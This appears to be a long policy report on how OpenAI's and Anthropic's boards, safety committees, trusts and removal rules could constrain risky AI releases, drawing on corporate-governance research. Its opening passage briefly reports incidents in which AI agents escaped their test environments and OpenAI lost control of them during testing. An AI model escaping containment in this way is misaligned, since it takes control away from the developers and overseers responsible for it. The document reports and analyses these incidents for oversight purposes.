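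There is less evidence about the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew beforehand that agents had been escaping their test environments. California's attorney general sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. These figures don't show how many incidents the directors knew about, but if they knew no more than the public, the committee was supervising with knowledge of about a third of the incidents.

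In early September, two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model received this label because, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The committee makes the final decision on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee must have approved Astra, or at least chosen not to stop it, a few days before Christiano joined.

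In late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. An essay credited to Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company calls this a safety decision made "at a real competitive cost", as paraphrased in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The account credits the company with the decision but doesn't specify whether the committee demanded the pause, approved it or learned of it afterwards. The committee's role is also unclear in OpenAI's decision, reported by the Wall Street Journal, to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Halting a release is the one step the committee can certainly take, but management may have acted first, perhaps because it expected the committee to object, which would also be a form of influence.

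### Anthropic's committee and the White House accord

According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the two members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Neither is an Anthropic founder or executive. The Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi held the other three board seats, so the trust, whose trustees have no money at stake, must have chosen both committee members.

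Anthropic's committee has a weaker legal position than OpenAI's. A board committee normally has only the powers its board gives it, and the board can take them back by majority vote. Anthropic's committee is part of the board it advises, and its members have the ordinary duty of PBC directors to balance safety with stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's committee answers to a different organisation and has a contract with the company. Its separation from the company is incomplete, though, because the directors who sit on both boards could change the committee's authority by a vote of the Foundation's board, provided they told California first.

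The Reuters report does not describe what Anthropic's committee may require of management. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, sensibly suggests testing any such power by asking whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026, so it has not yet faced that test in public.

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for a board committee, internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the companies also agreed to prevent their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

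OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, so the accord could make the most difference at the other companies. Most committee members there would be directors of ordinary businesses, who would struggle to defend a delay that mainly protected strangers. A committee would still give safety staff somewhere to take a warning that their managers had dismissed.

### Do independent or expert directors make firms more careful?

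There are too few AI companies to study board independence statistically, so the nearest evidence comes from banks, whose failures also harm people who own no shares. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) compared 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. It attributed part of the difference to new share sales. Firms with more independent boards raised more capital, which protected their lenders to the detriment of existing shareholders. A safety mandate may similarly require shareholders to accept losses to protect others.

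Minton, Taillard and Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. They thought these directors had supported risks that looked profitable for stockholders at the time. The study shows a correlation, and banks that wanted more risk may have recruited more financial experts. Still, it gives reason not to assume that a director who understands a danger will want less of it. The director's goal also matters, and a mission-only rule at least changes that goal.

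Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 on the strength of their risk management, including the rank and pay of the chief risk officer and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks with higher scores were less exposed to extreme losses. The controls may not explain all of the difference, since careful banks may also be the ones that hire strong risk officers. The result still suggests that a safety committee will do better if a senior official inside the company reports to it.

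### Whether outsiders know enough to say no

The common objection to independent directors is that they know too little to challenge management. They meet occasionally, have other jobs and rely on executives for most of their information. OpenAI's history supports this objection. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Directors who believe their main source is unreliable have few good ways to check what they are told.

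Research on ordinary companies suggests that the objection is right in some cases. After the Enron scandal, new American rules forced some firms to add outside directors, while others already had enough. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the added directors. They improved performance at firms where information was easy for outsiders to obtain and worsened it where information was hard to obtain. Frontier AI developers surely belong in the second group, since a model's behavior can surprise even their own researchers.

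Technical experts can close some of the distance. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and doesn't think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to make that risk acceptable. His seat gives the public an expert on OpenAI's board but takes away some of his help in government. He has kept his post there, so he must stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations.

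Directors can still be useful without knowing as much as management. A committee that must approve a release can withhold approval until it has seen the test results, even if it couldn't run the tests itself. This is probably how questions led to the delays Kolter described. The method fails when directors don't know there is anything to ask about, as may have happened with the escaping agents.

Outside evaluators could help with that. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work with its internal models and systems. They may receive source code, training data and records from monitoring tools, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and reports will follow. Directors can read a public report without it first passing through the executives whose work it assesses. But evaluators study only the questions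 they agreed to, and the committee still needs someone to read their findings closely and follow them up.

It is not clear that the Foundation has any staff to oversee the Group. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that it did, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. When asked in court about safety researchers, Taylor described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation doesn't have to accept that arrangement, because it already has the right to ask the Group for people at no cost, and its own board would settle any dispute about how many it needs.

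## Seats and votes for employees, users and the public

OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions both refer to humanity, but only directors, trustees, founders and investors help choose the companies' directors. Other people can influence a board in four main ways, and the two companies rely mostly on the weakest of these.

### Four forms of representation

A group has a board seat when one of its members serves as a director, whether or not the group chose that member. If a chief executive put an engineer on the board, for example, the staff would have a seat but would not have chosen who filled it. A right to elect lets the group choose a director, who may be an outsider. A right to nominate is weaker because somebody else can refuse the nominee, as Anthropic's nominating committee reportedly can with one of the trust's four nominees.

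A right to be consulted requires the company to hear a group before acting. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) describes the Netherlands' strong version of this right. Employees' elected representatives may advise on all major strategic decisions and can appeal to a court if the employer ignores their advice, although the court usually overturns only obviously negligent decisions.

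A duty to consider requires directors to weigh a group's interests. They can do this without ever speaking to anyone in it.

| Form | What the group can do | At OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Argue and vote through one of its members | Executives have seats, but the known terms reserve none for other staff, users or the public |
| Right to elect or nominate | Choose or propose a director | None for these groups in the known terms |
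| Right to be consulted | Give its view before a decision | Occasional exercises that the companies chose to hold |
| Duty to consider | Nothing directly | Applies at both, through their charters and PBC law |

Employees can own shares, and Anthropic has a separate Class E stock for them, but the trust and the general stockholder vote fill all seven seats on its board.

### Who can be heard under a duty to consider

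When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it argued that customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating, but the general public cannot, because it has no contract with the company.

This is a good argument for representing the public, and it resembles the usual one for representing stockholders. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman defend stockholder control partly by arguing that stockholders receive whatever is left after everyone else's contracts are paid, so no contract can protect them. A person harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model made possible also has no contract to protect them.

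Anthropic's argument is less convincing for employees and users. An engineer can bargain over pay but would find it much harder to bargain for a three-month delay that protects strangers. Most users accept standard terms or go elsewhere.

These groups also cannot sue over how a PBC balances profit against other interests, because only stockholders can. Delaware requires the company to report on its public benefit to stockholders, but not to the people affected. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), the first open letter from the campaign of that name, objected that the only people able to challenge the balance would have strong financial reasons to favor returns.

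The letter opposed an earlier plan under which OpenAI's nonprofit would have lost control. In the final version the nonprofit kept control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce its directors' duties on the public's behalf. Each state's voters elect its attorney general, so some members of the public have an indirect influence on OpenAI, but the two states contain about 0.5% of the world's population.

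### Worker directors and the German reform of 1994

Several European countries give employees much more than this by legally reserving board seats for directors whom workers elect, a practice called codetermination. In Germany these directors sit on a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and dismisses the executives and approves major decisions such as large investments.

From 1952, almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board. A reform exempted corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but older corporations had to keep their worker directors. The cut-off date came from a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

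Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used the reform to compare similar companies with and without worker directors (*Labor in the Boardroom*, 2019). They compared corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after. To check that age alone did not explain any difference, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

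The reform changed who sat on boards but made little difference to pay. Among listed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29 per cent of the seats in those dating from 1994 or earlier and about 3 per cent in younger ones. After adjusting for the kind of people each company employed, the study estimated that companies with worker directors paid between 0.4 and 2.3 per cent more, and its main comparisons ruled out a difference above 4 per cent. Employees' share of the value produced at these companies was about 3 percentage points lower, which is within the margin of error.

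Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had roughly 56 to 80 per cent more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker (0.44 to 0.59 log points). This contradicts a well-known prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who argued in 1979 that workers with a say in running a company would take its wealth for themselves, and that investors would foresee this and stop supplying money. The margins of error are wide, so the true difference could be far smaller, but the estimates are not evidence that investment fell. Output per worker was 2 to 8 per cent higher, with a standard error of 11 to 12 per cent, which is too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

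### Evidence from other countries

In the early 1990s, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to board representation. According to research that Jäger and colleagues reviewed in 2021, pay rose by about 1.6 per cent compared with similar companies that the law did not cover, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.2 per cent to a rise of 3.4 per cent. The share of workers who left without moving to another job fell by 2 percentage points. Workers rated their jobs more highly but took as much sick leave as before.

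Older research on German worker directors and company performance is mixed. Of 30 studies covered in an earlier survey, 10 found a benefit, 11 found no effect and 9 found harm. Most of these studies compared companies with and without worker directors, so they are less reliable than studies of a sudden change in the law.

The review also tested whether the effects appear only when a whole country changes its rules. It examined ten reforms in data from 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019, comparing each reforming country with a weighted mix of others that had similar economic records. It found no effect on wage growth, productivity growth, economic growth or strikes. The estimates are imprecise, and most of the reforms extended existing arrangements. The journal version, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), is slightly more favourable to codetermination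 and allows for moderate gains in productivity, pay and job stability.

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that a newer study found similarly small effects in France, which introduced worker directors at large companies in 2015 and has far more hostile labour relations than Germany or the Nordic countries. This counts against the explanation that the effects were small because German and Nordic employers already consulted their staff.

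A better explanation is that worker directors have little power over the largest decisions. They usually hold a minority of the seats. Even in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers elect half the supervisory board, the stockholders' side has a tie-breaking vote. In a Finnish survey, 30 per cent of worker representatives thought they could improve working conditions, but fewer than 5 per cent thought they could affect strategy. Worker directors elsewhere told interviewers that management had usually decided strategic questions before those questions reached them.

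### What wages cannot reveal about safety

None of these studies measured harm to people outside the company. The closest outcome they measured was sick leave, which concerns the workers' own health. A finding that worker directors have no effect on wages does not show how they would vote on releasing a dangerous product.

The German companies were also unlike AI developers. Fewer than 7 per cent of the younger stock corporations reached 500 employees. The study left out companies in scientific research, because German law exempts businesses with mainly scientific, charitable or educational aims from having worker directors. A mission-driven AI developer in Germany might try to claim this exemption.

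German coal and steel offer a closer parallel. After the Second World War, the Allies gave workers half the board seats at large companies in these industries. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace*, explain that coal and steel industrialists had helped to finance the Nazis and had supplied the machinery of both world wars, and that the Allies wanted to prevent this from happening again. So lawmakers used worker directors to protect outsiders from a dangerous industry. But the main statistical study of these boards cannot show whether the worker directors would have refused to make weapons, because it measured pay, which rose by 5 to 6 per cent in iron and steel and did not change in mining.

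The research is therefore most useful for judging the downsides of employee seats. It provides little evidence that a minority of worker directors would drive away investment. It also provides little evidence that they would restrain a reckless company, since worker directors say they can't influence strategic decisions, and releasing a model is a decision of that kind.

### Employee directors at an AI developer

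Two bills that Democratic US senators introduced in 2018 would have let employees of large American companies elect some of the directors. The Reward Work Act would have given them a third of the board's seats, and the Accountable Capitalism Act 40 per cent. Neither became law. On OpenAI Group's nine-seat board, employees would have three seats under the first bill and four under the second, so the Foundation would still have a majority.

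Employee directors would be harder to fit on Anthropic's board, because the trust's seats must form a majority. Three employee directors and four trust directors would fill all seven seats, leaving none for the general stockholder vote. If employees had a third of the seats, the board would need at least nine members to include one director from the general vote (three for employees, five for the trust and one from the general vote). At 40 per cent, it would need at least fifteen. The founders, who control the general vote, would lose the most from either bill.

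The companies could also act without a new law. Either could give a body chosen by employees a share with the right to elect one director, much as Anthropic did for its trust, although OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval. Jäger and colleagues warn that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 tightly limits shared governance between American employers and workers. A simpler option is for OpenAI's Foundation to appoint a director nominated by staff, although it could stop doing so at any time.

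The best reason to have an employee director is that the board gets better information about the company. Staff who noticed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack might have reported them to a colleague on the board sooner than to a chair they had never met. Evidence from Europe supports this to some extent, since worker directors there give other directors a closer view of how the company operates.

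Employees' shareholdings are a serious objection to giving them seats or votes. Worker directors in Germany speak mainly for people who live on wages, but many employees of AI developers own valuable stock. An engineer who earns $500,000 a year and holds $5 million in shares would gain a full year's pay if an early release raised the share price by 10 per cent. In November 2023, when almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned, many had equity that his dismissal had put at risk. They may also have believed that the board was wrong, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

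A rule OpenAI once had could help limit conflicts of interest for employee directors who own shares. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Under such a rule, an employee director with shares could tell the board what engineers were seeing and argue for a delay, but could not vote on it. Sweden similarly bars worker directors from board decisions about collective bargaining and industrial action, where they have a different conflict of interest.

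A company could instead let only safety staff vote for the employee director. They would know more about the risks than other employees, but management hires them and could change the result by moving people between teams.

Employee directors might also leak confidential information, though they owe the same duty of confidentiality as other directors. What they learn on the board can inform the workers' side in wage bargaining, as Jäger and colleagues note. A leak about an unfixed security flaw would do far more damage than one about a pay offer. A company could withhold the technical details of a flaw from every director who does not need them, which would also guard against leaks by careless outside directors.

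There is less evidence for the fear that employee directors would split the board. German supervisory boards often vote unanimously, and worker directors often defer to the stockholders' side because workers also gain when the company does well. In a German survey, 57 per cent of companies where workers held a third of the seats called this an advantage and 19 per cent a disadvantage. Where workers held half the seats, 34 per cent called it an advantage and 38 per cent a disadvantage. But unanimous votes can mean that the worker directors changed nothing. Some German companies have moved influence into subcommittees that the stockholders' representatives control, and an AI developer could likewise give its staff a board seat but keep that director off the safety committee.

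The political theorist Isabelle Ferreras goes much further and proposes two chambers, one elected by stockholders and one by workers, with major decisions needing the consent of both. No country with worker directors has tried this. At an AI developer, the effect would depend on which decisions needed consent. Employees could stop a release if releases needed it, and employees with a lot of stock could stop a delay if delays did.

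### How ICANN divides its seats

Some organisations outside AI reserve board seats for several groups. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numeric addresses, has sixteen voting directors. Its bylaws divide the right to select them as follows.

| Who selects | Voting seats |
|---|---|
| A nominating committee of delegates from ICANN's various communities | 8 |
| The organisation for generic domains such as .com | 2 |
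| The organisation for country domains such as .de | 2 |
| The organisation for internet addresses | 2 |
| The At-Large community, which speaks for individual users | 1 |
| The chief executive, who sits by virtue of the post | 1 |

No single group directly fills enough seats to win a board vote on its own. The nominating committee can look for skills the board lacks, and the eight directors it selects don't depend on any one group for their seats.

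To address divided loyalties, ICANN's bylaws require directors to act as individuals in ICANN's best interests, not as representatives of whoever selected them. Directors must disclose their business ties every year and abstain when they have a financial interest in a decision. These rules can't remove a director's sympathy for the industry that chose them, but they give colleagues grounds to object when a director openly acts as its agent. The community organisations can also recall directors.

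Governments have no vote, and a serving government official cannot be a director. Governments send a liaison who may speak at board meetings, and they give formal advice through a committee. When the committee's members agree on their advice, the board can reject it only with 60 per cent of its votes (ten of sixteen directors), and must then look for a solution both sides can accept.

An AI developer could copy ICANN's method more easily than its division of seats. ICANN's seats went to groups that already existed, such as companies that sell domain names, which had reasons to organise. People whom an AI model might harm in three years' time do not yet know that they belong to that group.

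### Elections, lotteries and government nominees

Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but no such board followed. Two attempts at online elections show how hard such a vote would be to carry out.

In 2000, ICANN invited internet users worldwide to elect five of its directors, one for each region. About 34,000 people voted, fewer than 150 of them in Africa, so any well-organised group could have decided the African seat. ICANN soon gave up direct elections.

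Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, but promised to follow the result only if at least 30 per cent of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted out of roughly a billion, or less than a tenth of one per cent. Nearly nine in ten opposed the company's proposals, including one to end these votes, but Facebook went ahead anyway. The threshold prevented a small, unrepresentative minority from binding the company, but it also made a binding result almost impossible.

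Choosing voters by lottery would avoid the problem of low turnout. A developer could draw a few hundred people at random, balance them by country, age and income, pay them for several weeks of work, and let them choose one director from a list of qualified candidates. The director would have a mandate from people who had studied the subject. An outside body would have to write the list and brief the panel, because the process would be weakest at those two points. Panel members would not need access to company secrets, because they would be judging candidates rather than models.

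Elected governments could nominate directors instead. The United States did this with Comsat, a private satellite company that Congress created in 1962. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, and stockholders elected the rest. Presidents also appointed five of the eighteen directors of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, but this did not prevent the accounting manipulation that regulators uncovered there in 2004.

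A government's nominee at an AI developer would have further conflicts of interest. Governments regulate these companies and also buy their models, including for military use. A government in a hurry to overtake a foreign rival might nominate directors who favoured speed. A director chosen by the United States could hardly claim to represent humanity, although an international body would find it harder to agree on a candidate. ICANN lets governments advise its board but gives them no votes on it, which seems safer.

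### OpenAI's commission and the limits of consultation

AI companies have experimented most with consultation, which takes no power from anyone. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for the behaviour of a language model, and trained an experimental model on those principles. The participants influenced how the model answered questions, but had no say in whether or when the company should release a model.

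OpenAI convened an advisory commission on its nonprofit in April 2025, during the dispute over its restructuring. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, led the commission. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who had run a large health foundation. OpenAI gave the commission 90 days to collect views from communities and advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. The commission reported in July, and OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations.

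The commission had some effect on how OpenAI gave money away. But OpenAI chose the members, limited the subject to philanthropy, and was free to ignore the advice. That made the commission a poor way for anyone worried about a particular model to raise concerns. It also ended when it delivered its report, before most of the safety incidents of 2026.

A standing panel could have more influence if the company had to respond to its advice. OpenAI or Anthropic could adopt a version of ICANN's rule, under which the board would need 60 per cent of its votes to reject the panel's advice on a release and would have to publish its reasons. Rejection would take six votes on OpenAI Group's nine-seat board and five on Anthropic's seven-seat board, so at Anthropic neither the trust's four directors nor the three from the general vote could reject the advice on their own.

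## Removing directors

An appointing body that could not remove directors would be unable to correct a bad appointment until the director's term ended. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust both have the right to remove directors. The Foundation can apparently remove any director on OpenAI Group's board, while Anthropic's trust reportedly needs the consent of a founder-controlled committee to remove the director in one of its four seats.

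### The Delaware rule

Section 141(k) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The majority is of all such shares, so unvoted shares have the same effect as votes against removal. Directors of a company with stockholders cannot remove one another. OpenAI Group's board, for example, could dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive but could not remove him as a director.

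Directors can be removed without cause for any reason, but removal for cause requires serious misconduct and a chance for the director to answer the charges. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), a fight for control of the film company that owned MGM, the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that a campaign of harassment against the company could be cause, but not a wish to take control or a failure to cooperate with the company's president. By that standard, voting against a model's release is not cause for removal.

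The default changes if a company has a classified board. Stockholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A company cannot get this protection while keeping ordinary annual elections. In 2015 the Court of Chancery struck down provisions at VAALCO Energy, an oil producer, that allowed removal only for cause although every director stood for election each year. (Cumulative voting also limits removal, to protect a director whom a minority elected.)

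When one class of shares elects a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. This rule keeps other stockholders from undoing the choices of the Foundation or the trust. The statute doesn't apply this rule to removal for cause. Read literally, it might therefore allow Anthropic's founders, who have 50.1 per cent of the general vote, to remove a trust-elected director for serious misconduct, unless the charter reserves that power to the trust.

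### Written consent and removal by a court

Stockholders can remove a director at a meeting, but Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of the meeting. Stockholders can call a special meeting only if the charter or bylaws allow it.

Unless the charter forbids it, Section 228 lets stockholders act faster by signing a written consent and delivering it to the company, without a meeting or advance notice. They need as many votes as they would at a meeting that every stockholder attended, and the company must promptly tell those who did not sign. Many listed companies forbid written consent because it would let a group of large investors replace the board between annual meetings. Written consent suits an appointing body particularly well because, as a single holder, it does not need anyone else's signature.

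Under section 225, the Court of Chancery can remove a director who has already been convicted of a felony connected with the job, or whom a court has already found to have breached the duty of loyalty to the company. The company, or a stockholder suing on its behalf, must ask for the removal. The court must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. A director who honestly misjudged the danger of a model could not be removed this way, however bad the consequences.

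Section 225 is more useful for settling who the directors are. If a removed director claims the removal was invalid, the Court of Chancery can decide the question in an expedited case. Until then, the court often orders the company to avoid major decisions outside its ordinary business.

### OpenAI's older bylaws

A nonprofit has no stockholders to remove its directors. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, shows that the nonprofit addressed this in January 2016 by making every director a "member" as well, with rights much like a stockholder's. Under its bylaws, the members had "the exclusive right to remove a director", with or without cause, so the directors could remove one another by acting as members.

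Board members could remove a colleague at a meeting called with 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. A majority of those in office had to attend, and a majority of those present could decide, so on a board of six, three members could remove a colleague at a meeting of four. Members could also act by written consent without notice, but a majority of all members had to sign, which meant four on a board of six.

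In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two, Altman and then-chair Greg Brockman, from the board. If the 2016 rules still applied, the four did not need to warn them or invite them to a meeting.

These bylaws are at least partly out of date. They allow no more than seven directors, but the Foundation now appears to have eleven, so the members must have changed that limit and may have changed the rules on removal too.

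The original documents also contradicted each other. The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in December 2015 provides that the nonprofit "shall not have any members". Under Delaware law, a certificate of incorporation overrides conflicting bylaws, so a director removed by the "members" could have challenged the removal, unless OpenAI had amended the certificate by then.

### The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group

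The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the OpenAI Foundation's board "the power and authority" to remove OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock. The memorandum describes the power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for removal, so it does not rule out removal by a court and perhaps by others.

The memorandum does not specify how many votes the Foundation's board needs to remove a director from the Group's board. If a simple majority is enough, six of the Foundation's eleven directors can remove anyone. A two-thirds requirement would raise this to eight, so any four could block a removal. Nine of the eleven also sit on the Group's board, so it would not be hard to find four who oppose removing a fellow director.

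The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a material reduction in its Class N rights, but the memorandum requires no notice before it uses those rights to remove a director. The Foundation must also notify the state before any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but not before the Foundation's board removes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. A board majority tired of delays could replace him without changing the committee's written powers. Paul Christiano is currently the only other Foundation director eligible for the role, because the chair may not sit on the Group's board.

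Fried, a critic interviewed by Fortune (2026), argues that the directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were. Fortune adds that Altman selected the current board. Fried doesn't expect its members to do "anything crazy" soon, but he thinks a structure should be judged over decades, including by what less friendly successors might do with it. A right of removal that friendly directors never use does little to protect safety now, and a later board could use it to replace directors with people who care less about the mission.

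### Anthropic's trust and the seventh director

When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it said the trust would have the right to "select and remove" a growing part of the board. Financial Express reports that the revised prospectus still gives the trust power to remove a majority of directors.

The exception is the seventh director, whom the trust can't remove without the nominating committee's consent, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-assisted summary of the Associated Press story.

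Once the seat is filled, the limit on removal may matter more than the limit on appointment. To remove a director they regret choosing, the trustees need approval from a committee that the founders are expected to control, and the founders would have little reason to agree if the director usually voted with them. The director might also stay after the term ends, because under section 141(b) a director remains in office until a successor is elected, unless the director resigns or is removed. If the committee rejected every proposed successor, the same person could remain indefinitely.

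The limit also protects the director from the founders, because their committee can withhold consent to a removal but only the trust can start one. This could make the seventh director the most independent person on the board, but it could equally leave the company with a director who answers to neither the trust nor the founders.

The trust might challenge the limit in court, arguing from the VAALCO decision that section 141(k) guarantees the holder of the Class T share a right to remove directors without cause. Anthropic could reply that section 141(d) lets a charter set the terms of directors whom a single class elects, and that the trust accepted these terms. No known decision settles whether a charter can give a committee this kind of veto.

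The founders have much more power over the three directors elected in the general vote. Under the default rule, they could use Founder LLC to remove any of the three without support from public stockholders. According to UA.News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder for stockholders to remove directors. Any four of the seven founders could remove Dario Amodei from the board, unless a separate agreement protects his seat. He would still be chief executive until the board dismissed him.

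### How quickly an appointing body could replace a majority

Suppose six of the Foundation's eleven directors want to replace five of the nine directors of OpenAI Group. All five also sit on the Foundation's board, and the six have replacements ready. If the 2016 procedures still apply and a simple majority is enough, the six could proceed as follows.

1. Any two Foundation directors call a special meeting and give 48 hours' notice.
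2. At the meeting, the six vote to replace the five Group directors.
3. The Foundation, as holder of the Class N stock, signs a written consent that removes the five and elects their successors.
4. The Foundation delivers the consent to OpenAI Group, and the new directors take office.

This would take a little over two days. The old bylaws allowed a faster route. The six could first sign a consent as members and remove the five from the Foundation's board without notice. Acting in writing required the agreement of every director, and the six would now be the entire board, so they could use the Class N stock the same afternoon.

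Both routes would fail if one of the six changed their mind. If the Foundation needed two thirds of its directors to remove someone from the Group's board, the meeting route would need eight votes, so at least two of the five would have to support their own removal. The memorandum's 21-day notice would probably not apply, because the Foundation would still control the company and keep the same Class N rights.

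Anthropic's trust holds a single Class T share, so it can act quickly once enough trustees agree. If Anthropic's charter allows the trust to act by written consent, the trustees could replace three directors in a day. But a majority of the seven-member board requires four seats, and on the Associated Press's reading, the trustees can't replace the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent.

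| Board | What replacing a majority requires | Shortest time, with candidates ready |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group, with a Foundation meeting | Six of eleven Foundation directors, if a simple majority is enough | Just over two days |
| OpenAI Group, without a meeting | The same six directors, if the 2016 rules on members still apply | Hours |
| Anthropic, with the committee's consent | Trustees' decision and consent for the seventh director | Hours |
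| Anthropic, if the committee refuses | The trust can replace only three directors | No fixed date |
| Ordinary company with a classified board | Victory at two annual elections, if stockholders cannot remove directors without cause | About a year |

These times apply only if nobody disputes the result. If the removed directors sued under section 225, the new board might have to postpone its most important decisions for weeks or longer, including the one that prompted the removals. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to report the change publicly within four business days. OpenAI has no such duty while its shares are unlisted.

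The speed of replacing directors matters because Anthropic's trust has a right to advance warning of some decisions. loops found that the charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the trustees heard on Monday about a transfer planned for Friday, they could have three new directors in place by Tuesday, but those directors would need a fourth vote to pass a resolution stopping it. loops also notes that the trust is party to an unpublished voting agreement that may restrict whom it appoints, so the trustees might have to check their candidates against the agreement first.

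### The classified board after the founders

Once Anthropic's Class F share lapses, its board will divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL. Reuters notes that this design was once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, in which a buyer seeks control against the board's wishes. Most large American companies have moved this century to electing all directors annually, which makes their boards more responsive to stockholders.

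On a fully classified seven-seat board, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. A buyer with most of the votes could win two or three seats at the first annual meeting and would need the second to reach a majority of four. This would take about a year if the buyer acquired its shares just before a meeting, and nearly two years if it acquired them just after one. At Anthropic, the buyer could not gain a majority this way while the trust kept its own seats.

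If the classified board's three groups include the trust's directors, Delaware's default would allow their removal only for cause, though a charter can preserve removal without cause. Under that default, the board structure meant to defend against hostile buyers would also protect the trust's directors from the trust. In the filing, Anthropic describes the trust's general authority to elect and remove Class T directors without limiting it to misconduct, but the charter's wording would decide whether the trust needs cause.

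Staggered terms don't prevent a sale that the directors accept. Twitter's directors had staggered terms when Elon Musk offered to buy the company in 2022, and they accepted his offer. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press, in the story carried by La Nación, that even directors with doubts about Musk would have breached their duties by refusing, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. A PBC's directors could take other interests into account and refuse. Protected tenure would then give them time to hold out against stockholders who preferred the money.

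### What studies of classified boards have found

There is good evidence that classified boards slow down takeovers. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examined hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. An effective classified board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 per cent and cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34 to 14 per cent.

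Researchers disagree about whether classified boards are good for stockholders. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) studied American listed companies from 1995 to 2002 and found that those with classified boards had a meaningfully lower Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. The link was stronger when the charter established the classified board, which stockholders cannot change by themselves, than when the bylaws did. Bebchuk and Cohen took this as a sign that protection from removal was reducing value, although they considered their evidence of causation only suggestive.

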